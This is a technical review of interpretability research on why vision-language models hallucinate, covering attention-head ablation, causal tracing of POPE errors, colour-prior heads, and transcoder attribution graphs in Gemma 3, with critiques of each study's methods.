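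Together, the studies make it likely that some errors arise after the model has encoded the relevant evidence. The best support comes from the attention experiment and the finding that correct answers about colour depend on visual tokens in the middle layers. The studies do not establish that most errors arise this way, especially on POPE, where a bias towards "yes" can be mistaken for knowledge of the right answer. They also do not show that vision encoders are good enough in general, because the questions cover only an object's presence, colour, material or shape. An encoder that captures these may still lose small text or an object's exact position.

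## Switching off attention heads and layers that drive hallucination

If a model can count three waterlilies in a picture but describes four when the prompt says four, it may have a component that carries the wrong number from the prompt to the answer. Researchers look for such components by ablation, which means removing or weakening a component's output and checking whether the error disappears. Three studies from 2026 applied ablation to false numbers in the prompt, invented objects on POPE, and conflicts between a picture and memorised knowledge. All three changed many answers by altering selected heads or layers. The normal function of those heads and layers is less certain, and conclusions about it depend partly on the ablation method.

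### Zero, mean and scaled outputs

An attention head's output usually has a constant part and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of text-only models, uses this split to explain how two common kinds of ablation differ. For an input $x$, the head's output is

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is its average over a reference set and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation for this input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with $\mu$, which removes only the deviation. Output scaling multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks both.

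Suppose a head raises the logit for "Yes" by 2 points on average and by 3 points for one photograph. Ignoring effects on later layers, zero ablation lowers the logit for that photograph by 3 points, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and halving the head's output lowers it by 1.5. The choice of method matters for hallucination because a head that favours "Yes" equally for every image would contribute to a language prior, and mean ablation would leave that contribution in place.

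Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance, because later layers may never have received a zero from it in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needs, from spoofing, which gives later layers a misleading or abnormal signal. To estimate how much damage each does, they replaced the output of each component of GPT-2 small with the constant that did the least damage on a name-completion task. For the median component, this damage was 11% of that from zero ablation and 33% of that from mean ablation, so most of the effect of both standard methods was spoofing. Zero and mean ablation can still give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its performance on school mathematics problems by about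 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

Ablation code can also fail to isolate the intended head. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs with a final matrix, so zeroing a slice of the layer's output removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes this mistake, which researchers can avoid by ablating the head before the matrix is applied.

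Removing almost any group of heads may change some answers, so researchers compare their chosen heads with random ones. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested how many random groups this comparison needs, using groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they stopped heads from attending to the image, the two most important groups lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, more than any of 250 random groups from the same layers.

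Steering the heads' attention, by contrast, did not clearly work better on any of the 12 selected groups than on random groups from the same layers, and the effect of a single random group ranged from −34 to +84 percentage points. Two of the 12 followed the method for finding gaze heads. Gandikota and Bau had compared gaze heads with only one random group, so their evidence that these heads have a special influence on the answer is weaker than it first appeared.

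### Describing more objects than the image holds

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, asked three models of about 7 billion parameters each to describe more objects than a picture contained. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image." The prompts overstated the number by one to five, and the researchers kept only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly.

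The models often corrected the prompt when there were two or three objects. With more than about four, they usually accepted the false number, even when it was 50 too high. Uncertainty may explain the change, because the models gave the true count a lower probability as the number of objects grew. Some answers included invented details to match the false number. Qwen2-VL, for example, described a third pair of leggings as white and without a pattern, although the picture showed only two pairs.

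To find the heads involved, Rudman and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its average over all token positions in the same input. This is milder than averaging over many inputs, because the average can still contain traces of the prompt and image. They measured how often the model switched from the prompt's number to the true one. Replacing the output of a single head corrected up to 49% of the hallucinated answers in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro.

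Removing several heads worked better than removing one, but the best number varied by model. Removing ten heads worked best in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro. In Qwen2-VL, removing three corrected 67% of the answers, but removing ten corrected only 3%, probably because it interfered with the model's ability to write. Removing the most effective group from each model reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt from 43%, 57% and 64% to 1%, 3% and 10%, respectively. Removing random heads made little difference.

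The table shows how often the models gave the true count when they stated a number, and how often they gave the true colour in a second test.

| Model | Heads removed | True count | True colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 47% → 84% | 1% → 79% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 38% → 79% | 20% → 70% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 31% → 74% | 15% → 45% |

Between 16% and 26% of the numbers were still wrong after ablation, more than the share that matched the prompt. So in some cases the model stopped copying the false number but gave another wrong one.

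The colour test used prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" with a picture of a yellow one. Rudman and colleagues had chosen the heads on the counting task, so the improvement on colour suggests that these heads carry more than numerical information. After ablation, 10% to 16% of answers mentioned no colour, which accounts for some of the drop in false colours. General performance did not decline, so the ablation had not simply damaged the models.

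### Copying true and false information

These heads may pass on information from the prompt whether it is true or false. When the prompt gave the correct number, removing the heads made LLaVA-OneVision 18% less likely to give that number as a word. In Qwen2-VL, the correct word became 33% less likely and the correct digit 14% more likely. In Janus-Pro, the digit became less likely and the word more likely. Removing the heads therefore also changes how models use accurate prompts, which would be a disadvantage when a user knows something the image does not show clearly.

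The heads' attention patterns do not explain how the copying works. The most influential head attends mainly to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision, mainly to visual tokens in Janus-Pro, and to a mixture of the two in Qwen2-VL. Removing the heads raised attention to the image by up to 12 percentage points in one layer of LLaVA-OneVision, and by up to 4 or 5 points in the other models. Rudman and colleagues suggest that this shift helps the models rely on the image.

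It could also happen because the ablated model can no longer read the number in the prompt. Many of the heads are in the first layer, where they might help the model represent the "4". If the model couldn't read the number, it would have nothing to copy and would have to count. Asking the ablated model to repeat the number from the prompt would show whether it can still read the number.

### Two groups of components on POPE

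POPE questions make no false claim, so a model that invents an object in response has no wrong number to copy. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these hallucinations in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, treating each attention or MLP layer as one component. They ran 1,000 adversarial questions per model, added noise to the visual tokens, and restored one component at a time to measure its indirect effect on the logit difference.

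The researchers compared each component's effect on questions where the model correctly rejected an absent object with its effect on questions where the model invented one. They counted a component as part of the circuit if the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and the two averages were more than 0.3 standard deviations apart. They call the components with a larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway.

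This rule selected 26 to 48 components per model, or 36% to 75% of all attention and MLP layers. The hallucination pathway ranged from 6 components in InternVL3-8B to 30 in LLaVA-1.6. These are large parts of the network compared with the three or ten heads that Rudman and colleagues removed.

The method cannot detect language priors. A component that makes "Yes" more likely regardless of the image has the same output in the clean and noisy runs, so restoring it has an indirect effect of zero, even if the component is a main cause of hallucination.

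Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the components in a pathway carry overlapping information. They restored all of them at once and compared the joint effect with the individual ones:

$$\text{MagDiff} = |\text{IE}(\text{pathway})| - \sum_i |\text{IE}(C_i)|$$

Here IE is the indirect effect and $C_i$ is one component. If each of three components restores 1 logit alone, but all three together restore only 1.2, the result is −1.8, and the joint effect is 40% of the sum of the individual effects. Across the five models, this percentage ranged from 7% to 69% and averaged 32%, which the researchers interpret as strong redundancy.

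Effects that cancel out would give the same result. Two components with effects of +1 and −1 could have a joint effect of zero without sharing any information, yet the formula would give −2. Cancellation matters most for the hallucination pathway, where positive and negative effects were often mixed. In LLaVA, which had the lowest ratio, 63% of the individual effects on hallucinated answers were positive and most of the rest were presumably negative.

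### The reported polarity flip

In all five models, the grounding components had a positive average effect on correct answers (+0.13 to +1.59 logits) and a negative one on hallucinated answers (−0.07 to −1.08). Liu, Zhong and colleagues call this a polarity flip. They infer that the visual evidence is still present during a hallucination, but that the language prior has redirected what these components encode.

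The flip may instead follow from sorting the questions by outcome. If restoring a component brings back a share $r$ of the clean run's behaviour, its indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = r \times (\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the noise leaves the model neutral, with a difference of 0, and the component restores half of the clean behaviour. On a question the model gets right, the clean difference might be +2, so the effect is +1. On a hallucinated question, the clean difference has to be negative. If it is −2, the effect is −1. The component does the same thing in both cases, but the sign changes because the clean answer is right in one group and wrong in the other.

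The researchers acknowledge that restoring a grounding component pulls the model towards its clean answer, which is wrong on these questions. This alone could explain the negative sign, without any change in what the component encodes. The selection rule also makes a lower effect on hallucinated answers likely, because it defines grounding components as those with a larger effect on correct ones. Dividing each effect by the total effect for the same question would be a fairer comparison. In the example, this gives 0.5 for both questions. If the ratios differed between correct and hallucinated answers, that would be evidence that the component's role had changed.

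A check with the logit lens has a similar weakness. In four of the five models, grounding layers moved the prediction towards the right answer when the model answered correctly and away from it when the model hallucinated. But when the final answer is wrong, some layers must have pushed the prediction towards that wrong answer, and the layers with the largest influence are the most likely to have done so.

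### Suppressing the hallucination pathway

Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested the hallucination pathway directly by scaling down its components' outputs. They chose the scaling factor for each model on 100 questions and planned to test it on 400 others. They report 40% to 76% fewer hallucinations, with accuracy falling by at most 2 percentage points. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions, assuming that half the questions are about absent objects, as in POPE.

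| Model | Components scaled | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12, to 25% | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10, to 50% | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 20, to 50% | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6, to 50% | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16, to 50% | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 |

The models stopped inventing some objects but began missing at least as many real ones, so a general shift towards answering "no" could explain the whole reduction in hallucination. LLaVA's fall from 5% to 3% is a difference of four questions.

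The figures for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B also seem to include the questions used to choose the settings. Llama invented an object on 13 of 50 questions in the selection set and 33 of 200 in the test set. Together that is 46 of 250, or 18.4%, which the paper reports as the baseline for the test set alone. The same calculation reproduces the baselines for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B.

Scaling all 30 of LLaVA's hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers scaled only the ten with the largest difference between hallucinated and correct answers, which they describe as a compact core. But scaling only the top three or five increased the number of invented objects from 10 to 13. With changes this small, it is hard to tell whether ten components is a meaningful cutoff.

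Two control experiments give mixed support. Scaling the same number of random components increased the hallucination rate by an average of 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models tested, so the choice of components matters. Completely switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models. The researchers take this as a sign that the two pathways have different functions, but removing the attention or MLP output of 11 to 29 layers might ruin a model whatever those layers do. The contrast was less clear when the grounding components' output was only halved. In InternVL3-14B, this reduced invented objects from 10 to 4 of the 50 selection questions, while accuracy rose from 87% to 89%.

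Liu, Zhong and colleagues also compared scaling with two methods that alter hidden activity along a fixed direction. One removes the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers, and did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models tested. The other, inference-time intervention, adds a direction learned by a probe to selected attention heads. It lowered the hallucination rate by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling, but did slightly better than scaling in InternVL3-8B (11 points against 10). This comparison is imperfect because inference-time intervention changed individual heads, while scaling changed whole layers. The researchers conclude that hallucination involves several directions, and found that the leading one accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation within components.

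On AMBER, the same scaling reduced some types of error more than others. False "yes" answers about relations fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, while those about attributes fell noticeably only in Llama (23%) and InternVL3-8B (17%). The right answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so the test could not show whether scaling also made the models wrongly answer "no" to other questions. A general lean towards "no" could also produce the difference between error types if the models were more confident in their answers about attributes. The difference therefore only suggests that attribute errors depend on components other than those scaled.

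### Recalling an object's usual colour

A model can also follow the image when it should not. For example, it may answer "blue" when shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters on this kind of question. The models gave the usual colour 92% to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones.

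To find the components that bring up the usual colour, the researchers patched activations at the last token between two runs on the same picture, one asking for the colour "here" and the other for the colour "usually". They used only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model. They then selected "promoting" heads, those that most strongly moved the logits towards the other run's answer in both directions. Each model had 8 to 24 of these heads, mostly in the second half of the network.

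Next, they zero-ablated all the promoting heads at the last token. The middle columns of the table show how often this changed an answer from the usual colour to the picture's colour, or the reverse. The last column comes from a second search, which kept the question fixed and changed the picture.

| Model | Usual colour lost | Picture's colour lost | Picture's colour lost, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
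| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge. Removing heads that had the opposite effect in patching changed at most 19% of the usual-colour answers, although those groups were smaller.

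The first search may overstate the contrast. It compares two questions about the same picture, so it can select heads that respond to the word "usually". Removing them might stop the model from following the question, so it describes the picture instead. The second search found heads that mattered more for the picture's colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing those heads changed 40.6% of the answers that named the picture's colour but only 1.4% of those that named the usual colour, the reverse of the first result. Answers based on the image still appear more robust overall, because removing heads from the second search never changed as many of them as removing heads from the first changed answers naming the usual colour. But part of the asymmetry depends on the comparison used to find the heads.

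The heads support the usual-colour answer, but a single head can rarely restore it. When the researchers copied a promoting head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run, the answer changed to the picture's colour in 27% to 74% of cases. Copying in the opposite direction, which would restore the usual colour, changed the answer in at most 2.6% of cases. The paper cites both figures as evidence that the heads are sufficient to restore stored knowledge, although only the second tests this. Patching the whole hidden state at the last token restored the usual colour in at least half of cases, but only from layer 21 of 28 onward in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at the very end of LLaVA-NeXT.

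The effect of removing a single head varies by model. In PaliGemma 2 3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 59% of the usual-colour answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%, but removing all 21 together changed 68%.

MLP layers mattered less in most models. Removing the selected MLP layers changed 74% of the usual-colour answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 29% in the 7-billion-parameter version. The other three models had no MLP layers that promoted the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that MLP layers strengthen stored knowledge after the heads have selected it, which would fit earlier evidence that these layers store many of a language model's facts.

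The heads are not specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search on pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B. Removing the newly selected groups of heads changed 38% to 59% of answers based on stored knowledge and 4% to 14% of answers based on the picture. These rates are rough because each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

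A larger study shows that answers based on the image can also depend on particular heads. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) gave eleven open models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They selected the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the image-based answer and removed them by mean ablation. This reversed between 1.8% of the image-based answers in Gemma 3 12B and 25.2% in Emu3, while removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5% in any model. Strengthening the selected heads corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior instead of the image. These results qualify the idea that models follow the image by default, though most image-based answers stayed the same when the heads were removed.

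### Early and late layers

The studies differ on where the important components are. Seven of the ten heads that Rudman and colleagues removed from LLaVA-OneVision are in the first layer, as are two of the three they removed from Qwen2-VL. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found are mostly in the second half of the network, and those that Vankadaru and DuTell removed were also mostly in late layers.

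Some of this difference comes from the methods. Rudman and colleagues changed each head at every token position, including the position of the false number in the prompt, whereas Lietzow and colleagues changed heads only at the last token. If an early head reads a number or an object's name where it appears in the question and passes it on, changing that head only at the last token would miss its contribution. The late heads may therefore select the answer from information that earlier heads supply. Applying both methods to the same prompts would test this.

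Liu, Zhong and colleagues report that hallucination components tend to be in early layers and at the two ends of the network. The strongest component is in the last or second-to-last layer of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B, but in layer 7 of 32 in LLaVA, layer 16 of 40 in Llama and layer 2 of 48 in InternVL3-14B. They infer a shared pattern partly because a statistical test found no significant difference between models, but with so few components per model, the test could easily miss a real difference.

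The language backbone seems to affect which heads matter. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use the Qwen2 backbone, and they share five of the ten most influential heads in Rudman and colleagues' search. Two random sets of ten from the backbone's 784 heads would usually have none in common, so the copying heads probably existed before either model learned to process images. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B share a design but have backbones of different sizes, and their component profiles were no more alike than those of unrelated models.

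Heads with a similar influence can work differently. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues selected gave 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the question was about the picture than when it was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma 2, they attended to the image about equally in both cases but took different information from it. A search based on shifts in attention would find many of these heads in the first two model families but miss most of them in PaliGemma 2.

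## Tracing circuits through learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers each take part in many tasks, so finding an influential one does not reveal what it computes. Researchers therefore divide MLP layers into smaller units and trace how these affect one another. The units can be single neurons, but a neuron may respond to several concepts, so many researchers train an extra network that replaces the neurons with learned "features", each intended to stand for one concept. Two studies from 2026 traced features through Gemma 3 4B, an open vision-language model from Google. One examined why the model counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand.

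### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* as the result of a network having to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The network spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron serves many concepts.

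A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each number in $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature's encoder vector, its row in $W_e$, determines what activates it. Its decoder vector, its column in $W_d$, is what the feature adds to the result. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used a network of this kind to steer models towards the colour of a blue banana.

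A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to imitate the layer's output. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, write the two training losses in the same way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

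The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, with strength $\lambda$, so that only a few features are active at a time. Both Gemma studies dropped this penalty and kept only the largest activations at each position, 48 in one study and 64 in the other.

In the broccoli photograph, a sparse autoencoder might reveal that a hidden state contains "plate" and "dinner". A transcoder might reveal that an MLP layer responds to "plate" by adding "fork", and circuits are made of steps like this. Sparse autoencoders are less suited to finding such steps because each of their features typically combines a very large number of neurons, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* points out. Tracing one feature to the next would mean following all those neurons through the layer.

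### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a map of how a model reached one particular output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and token position, and the likeliest output tokens. It also has error nodes, which hold the part of each MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

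$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t} \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry information from the source's layer and position to the target's. To keep $J$ fixed, the method freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The edges into a feature then add up to its input, apart from a constant.

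Suppose a "hand" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.75 to a "five" feature, so the edge between them is 1.5. If a feature for the word "number" contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to "five" in the graph is 1.8, mostly from the "hand" feature.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With their usual settings, Ameisen and colleagues remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and name each group after the texts or images that activate it most.

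### Circuits in Gemma 3

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, adapted this method to images. They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers in Gemma's language backbone, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Building a graph for a simple question took another 20 minutes, and finding the inputs that activate about 1,000 of its features took 20 GPU-hours.

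To test a circuit, they set chosen features to new values during a run. If a feature has activation $z$ and the researcher wants $v$, the hidden state becomes

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. Steering changes individual features this way. Circuit patching changes a whole group, using features that the researchers found in another graph.

Yang and colleagues describe only one intervention in detail, which used pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". When they ran the model on the Mars picture, they suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated those for Earth's. Later features and the final answer then changed to Earth. The table compares this circuit with the others in the paper.

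| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Visual features of a planet lead to its name | Swapping the features changed the answer |
| A picture of Mars activates features for space shuttles | Graph only |
| A picture of a sea otter activates a sea lion feature | Graph only |
| Features for numerals and groups of three help to add numbers in a picture | Graph only |
| A visual hand feature leads to the answer "5" | Graph only |

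Yang and colleagues describe their circuits as genuine causal mechanisms, but the Mars experiment gives only partial support for this, and for only one circuit. The experiment changed a group of features at once, so it did not test the individual edges. The researchers also judged the results by inspection. They ran the interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and the original model might respond differently.

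### Five fingers instead of six

Yang and colleagues traced a hallucination in which Gemma, given a picture of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", answered 5. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 1 or 7.

In the graph, a path leads from the visual tokens through features for the number five to the output "5". According to the supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, a feature for the look of a hand, rather than one for the general concept, drives this path. The researchers found no feature for the number six or for six objects, but they did find features for the number two in the upper layers, perhaps because hands usually come in pairs.

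This error looks like a language prior triggered by the picture, since hands nearly always have five fingers. It is less clear whether the model ever had the correct count. When Yang and colleagues traced an addition problem shown as a picture, they found features that respond to groups of three objects, so the backbone can represent at least some counts. They found no similar features for the hand. In the supplement, they therefore suggest that a failure in the vision encoder is more likely, but in the main text they attribute the error to both the encoder and the backbone, where strong hand features supposedly suppress those for "6". The graph cannot confirm this suppression because it includes only active features.

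The missing "six" feature is also weak evidence that the encoder lost the sixth finger. The transcoders may never have learned such a feature, or the count may be in the error nodes. The visual tokens might also contain the sixth finger without any attention head carrying that information to the answer. But the encoder could easily have lost it, because Gemma pools 4,096 image patches into 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square of the resized picture, so two thin fingers could share one.

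Further experiments could separate these explanations. Running the model on a picture of six apples would help show whether the transcoders have a feature for six. A probe trained on the visual tokens of five- and six-fingered hands could test whether the encoder's output distinguishes them. Switching off the hand feature in the original model would test whether that feature causes the "5". Yang and colleagues report none of these experiments, so the six-finger circuit remains a hypothesis based on one graph.

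### Graphs of correct and hallucinated answers

Damianos and colleagues looked for differences between the graphs of many answers. They trained their own transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 features per layer, and sparse autoencoders of the same size for comparison. Both left about 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

The researchers used each method to find the ten image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In the examples they show, removing the patches found with the transcoder lowered the word's probability more. They report no averages, so it is hard to know how typical these examples are.

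As a check, they paired photographs with questions that don't need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the selected patches had almost no effect, but removing any other ten patches would probably have had no effect either, so this is weak evidence that the selected patches were well chosen. The graphs for these questions also had few connections from the image to the answer, which is more informative.

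For the main comparison, they took 150 of Gemma's answers to HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucination. GPT-5 had labelled 50 of them as correct and 100 as hallucinated. They measured five properties of each answer's graph. One was contribution entropy, which has the same form as the spatial entropy of an attention map:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ divided by the total activation of all features in all layers. Despite its name, contribution entropy measures how active the features are, so a strong feature with no effect on the answer still counts.

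| Property of the graph | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between the ends of a path, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

The last three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in entropy is tiny. An entropy of 3.748 corresponds to about 42 equally active features, and 3.705 to about 41.

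A classifier that used all five properties had an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, so these figures are noisy. Damianos and colleagues do not report how well contribution entropy works alone, but it had the second-smallest influence on the classifier, while token distance had the largest. Token distance depends on how long an answer is and where the traced word occurs in it, and Chen and colleagues found that position alone can predict many hallucinations in captions. Comparing words at similar positions would show whether the graphs add anything beyond position.

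### Do the features stand for single concepts?

Damianos and colleagues also checked whether their features were more specific than neurons are thought to be. Across 10,000 image-caption samples, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for just one token. About half were active for 21 to 100 tokens, and 45 were active for all 2,413 tokens in the sample. The researchers conclude that the features do not each represent a single concept.

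Requiring each feature to be active for only one token is a very strict test, however. A good "dog" feature should be active for "dog", "dogs" and "puppy", and perhaps for "leash", so the test can't show how many of the features active for a few dozen tokens mix unrelated concepts. The 45 universal features, though, clearly don't stand for any particular object.

Features with clear meanings might still not work independently. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on questions about coloured shapes. Switching off fewer than 0.5% of the features changed 57% of the answers. Strengthening one set of task-related features raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, but changing two sets together lowered it by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other.

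To keep the changes equal in size, Zhou multiplied the single set by 2 and the combined set by 0.5. According to the paper's formula, the first intervention doubles the features and the second halves them. If the code follows the formula, a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy may be that the second intervention weakened useful features.

### What the graphs leave out

Errors can build up over 34 layers, even if only 5% is unexplained at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained a more elaborate transcoder for a small language model. When they replaced all the MLP layers with it, the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same in only about half of test cases. An attribution graph avoids this drift by adding the error nodes, which make its output match the original model exactly. But error nodes have no inputs and no meaning, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one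 unusual prompt that Ameisen and colleagues traced, nearly all the nodes on the important tokens were error nodes. The transcoders may also reproduce a six-fingered hand poorly, since it is unusual too.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but does not show how the model recognised 1945. Similarly, for the comic panels that Gandikota and colleagues studied, a graph could trace the letter to the answer but would not show how the heads found the star.

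Images also make features harder to name. The surrounding text usually explains why a feature is active on a word, but a feature active on a visual token may be responding to an object, a texture or something the encoder copied from elsewhere in the picture. Yang and colleagues estimate that all 256 visual tokens of an image together may provide no more information about a feature than a single word does. Many features in the early layers were almost never active, and the researchers could not reliably identify the features for colours and simple patterns. This matters for errors about attributes because they may begin with such features.

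Researchers sometimes added a small set of images related to the picture they were tracing, such as 30 photographs of sea otters. This made the features easier to interpret, but it could also bias the labels. A feature for wet fur would look like a sea otter feature if most of the wet fur in the collection belonged to sea otters.

Plausible labels alone do not validate a graph. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Neither Gemma study reports a comparison with a randomly initialised model. Both studies use the same 4-billion-parameter model, and in their supplement Yang and colleagues work through only four cases, one of which is a hallucination.

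### Do neurons mix concepts?

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) argue that neurons in CLIP's vision encoder are hard to interpret because they respond to several features, which is a reason to study learned features instead. They also link these mixed neurons to a common error. When they gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle with the text "a green square", the regions that influenced its score included both shapes. CLIP seemed to detect "green" and "square" without binding them to the right objects.

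To look for mixed neurons, researchers made 500 pictures of coloured shapes and recorded 24,576 units, the outputs of the encoder's MLP layers. For each unit, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 attributes (shapes, colours and positions) appeared. One unit in layer 16 responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of attributes that scored higher for mixing also lay closer together in CLIP's output and were easier to confuse, although the researchers call this correlation weak.

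The score does not actually measure mixing. For two attributes $f_1$ and $f_2$, it amounts to

$$S = \sum_i \left( a^{(i)}_{f_1} + a^{(i)}_{f_2} \right)$$

where $a^{(i)}_{f}$ is attribute $f$'s share of the counts for unit $i$. Suppose 500 units respond only to red and 500 only to squares. Every unit contributes 1, so the score reaches its maximum of 1,000 even though no unit mixes the two. The correlation therefore provides no evidence that mixed neurons cause binding errors, and the study didn't change any units to test this.

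The choice of units is also questionable, because they are entries in the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, while most research on neurons concerns the hidden units inside the layer. Several studies in late 2026 found much less mixing in those hidden units than expected under the superposition account.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that neurons often look mixed because they start with one concept and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026),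 which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share.

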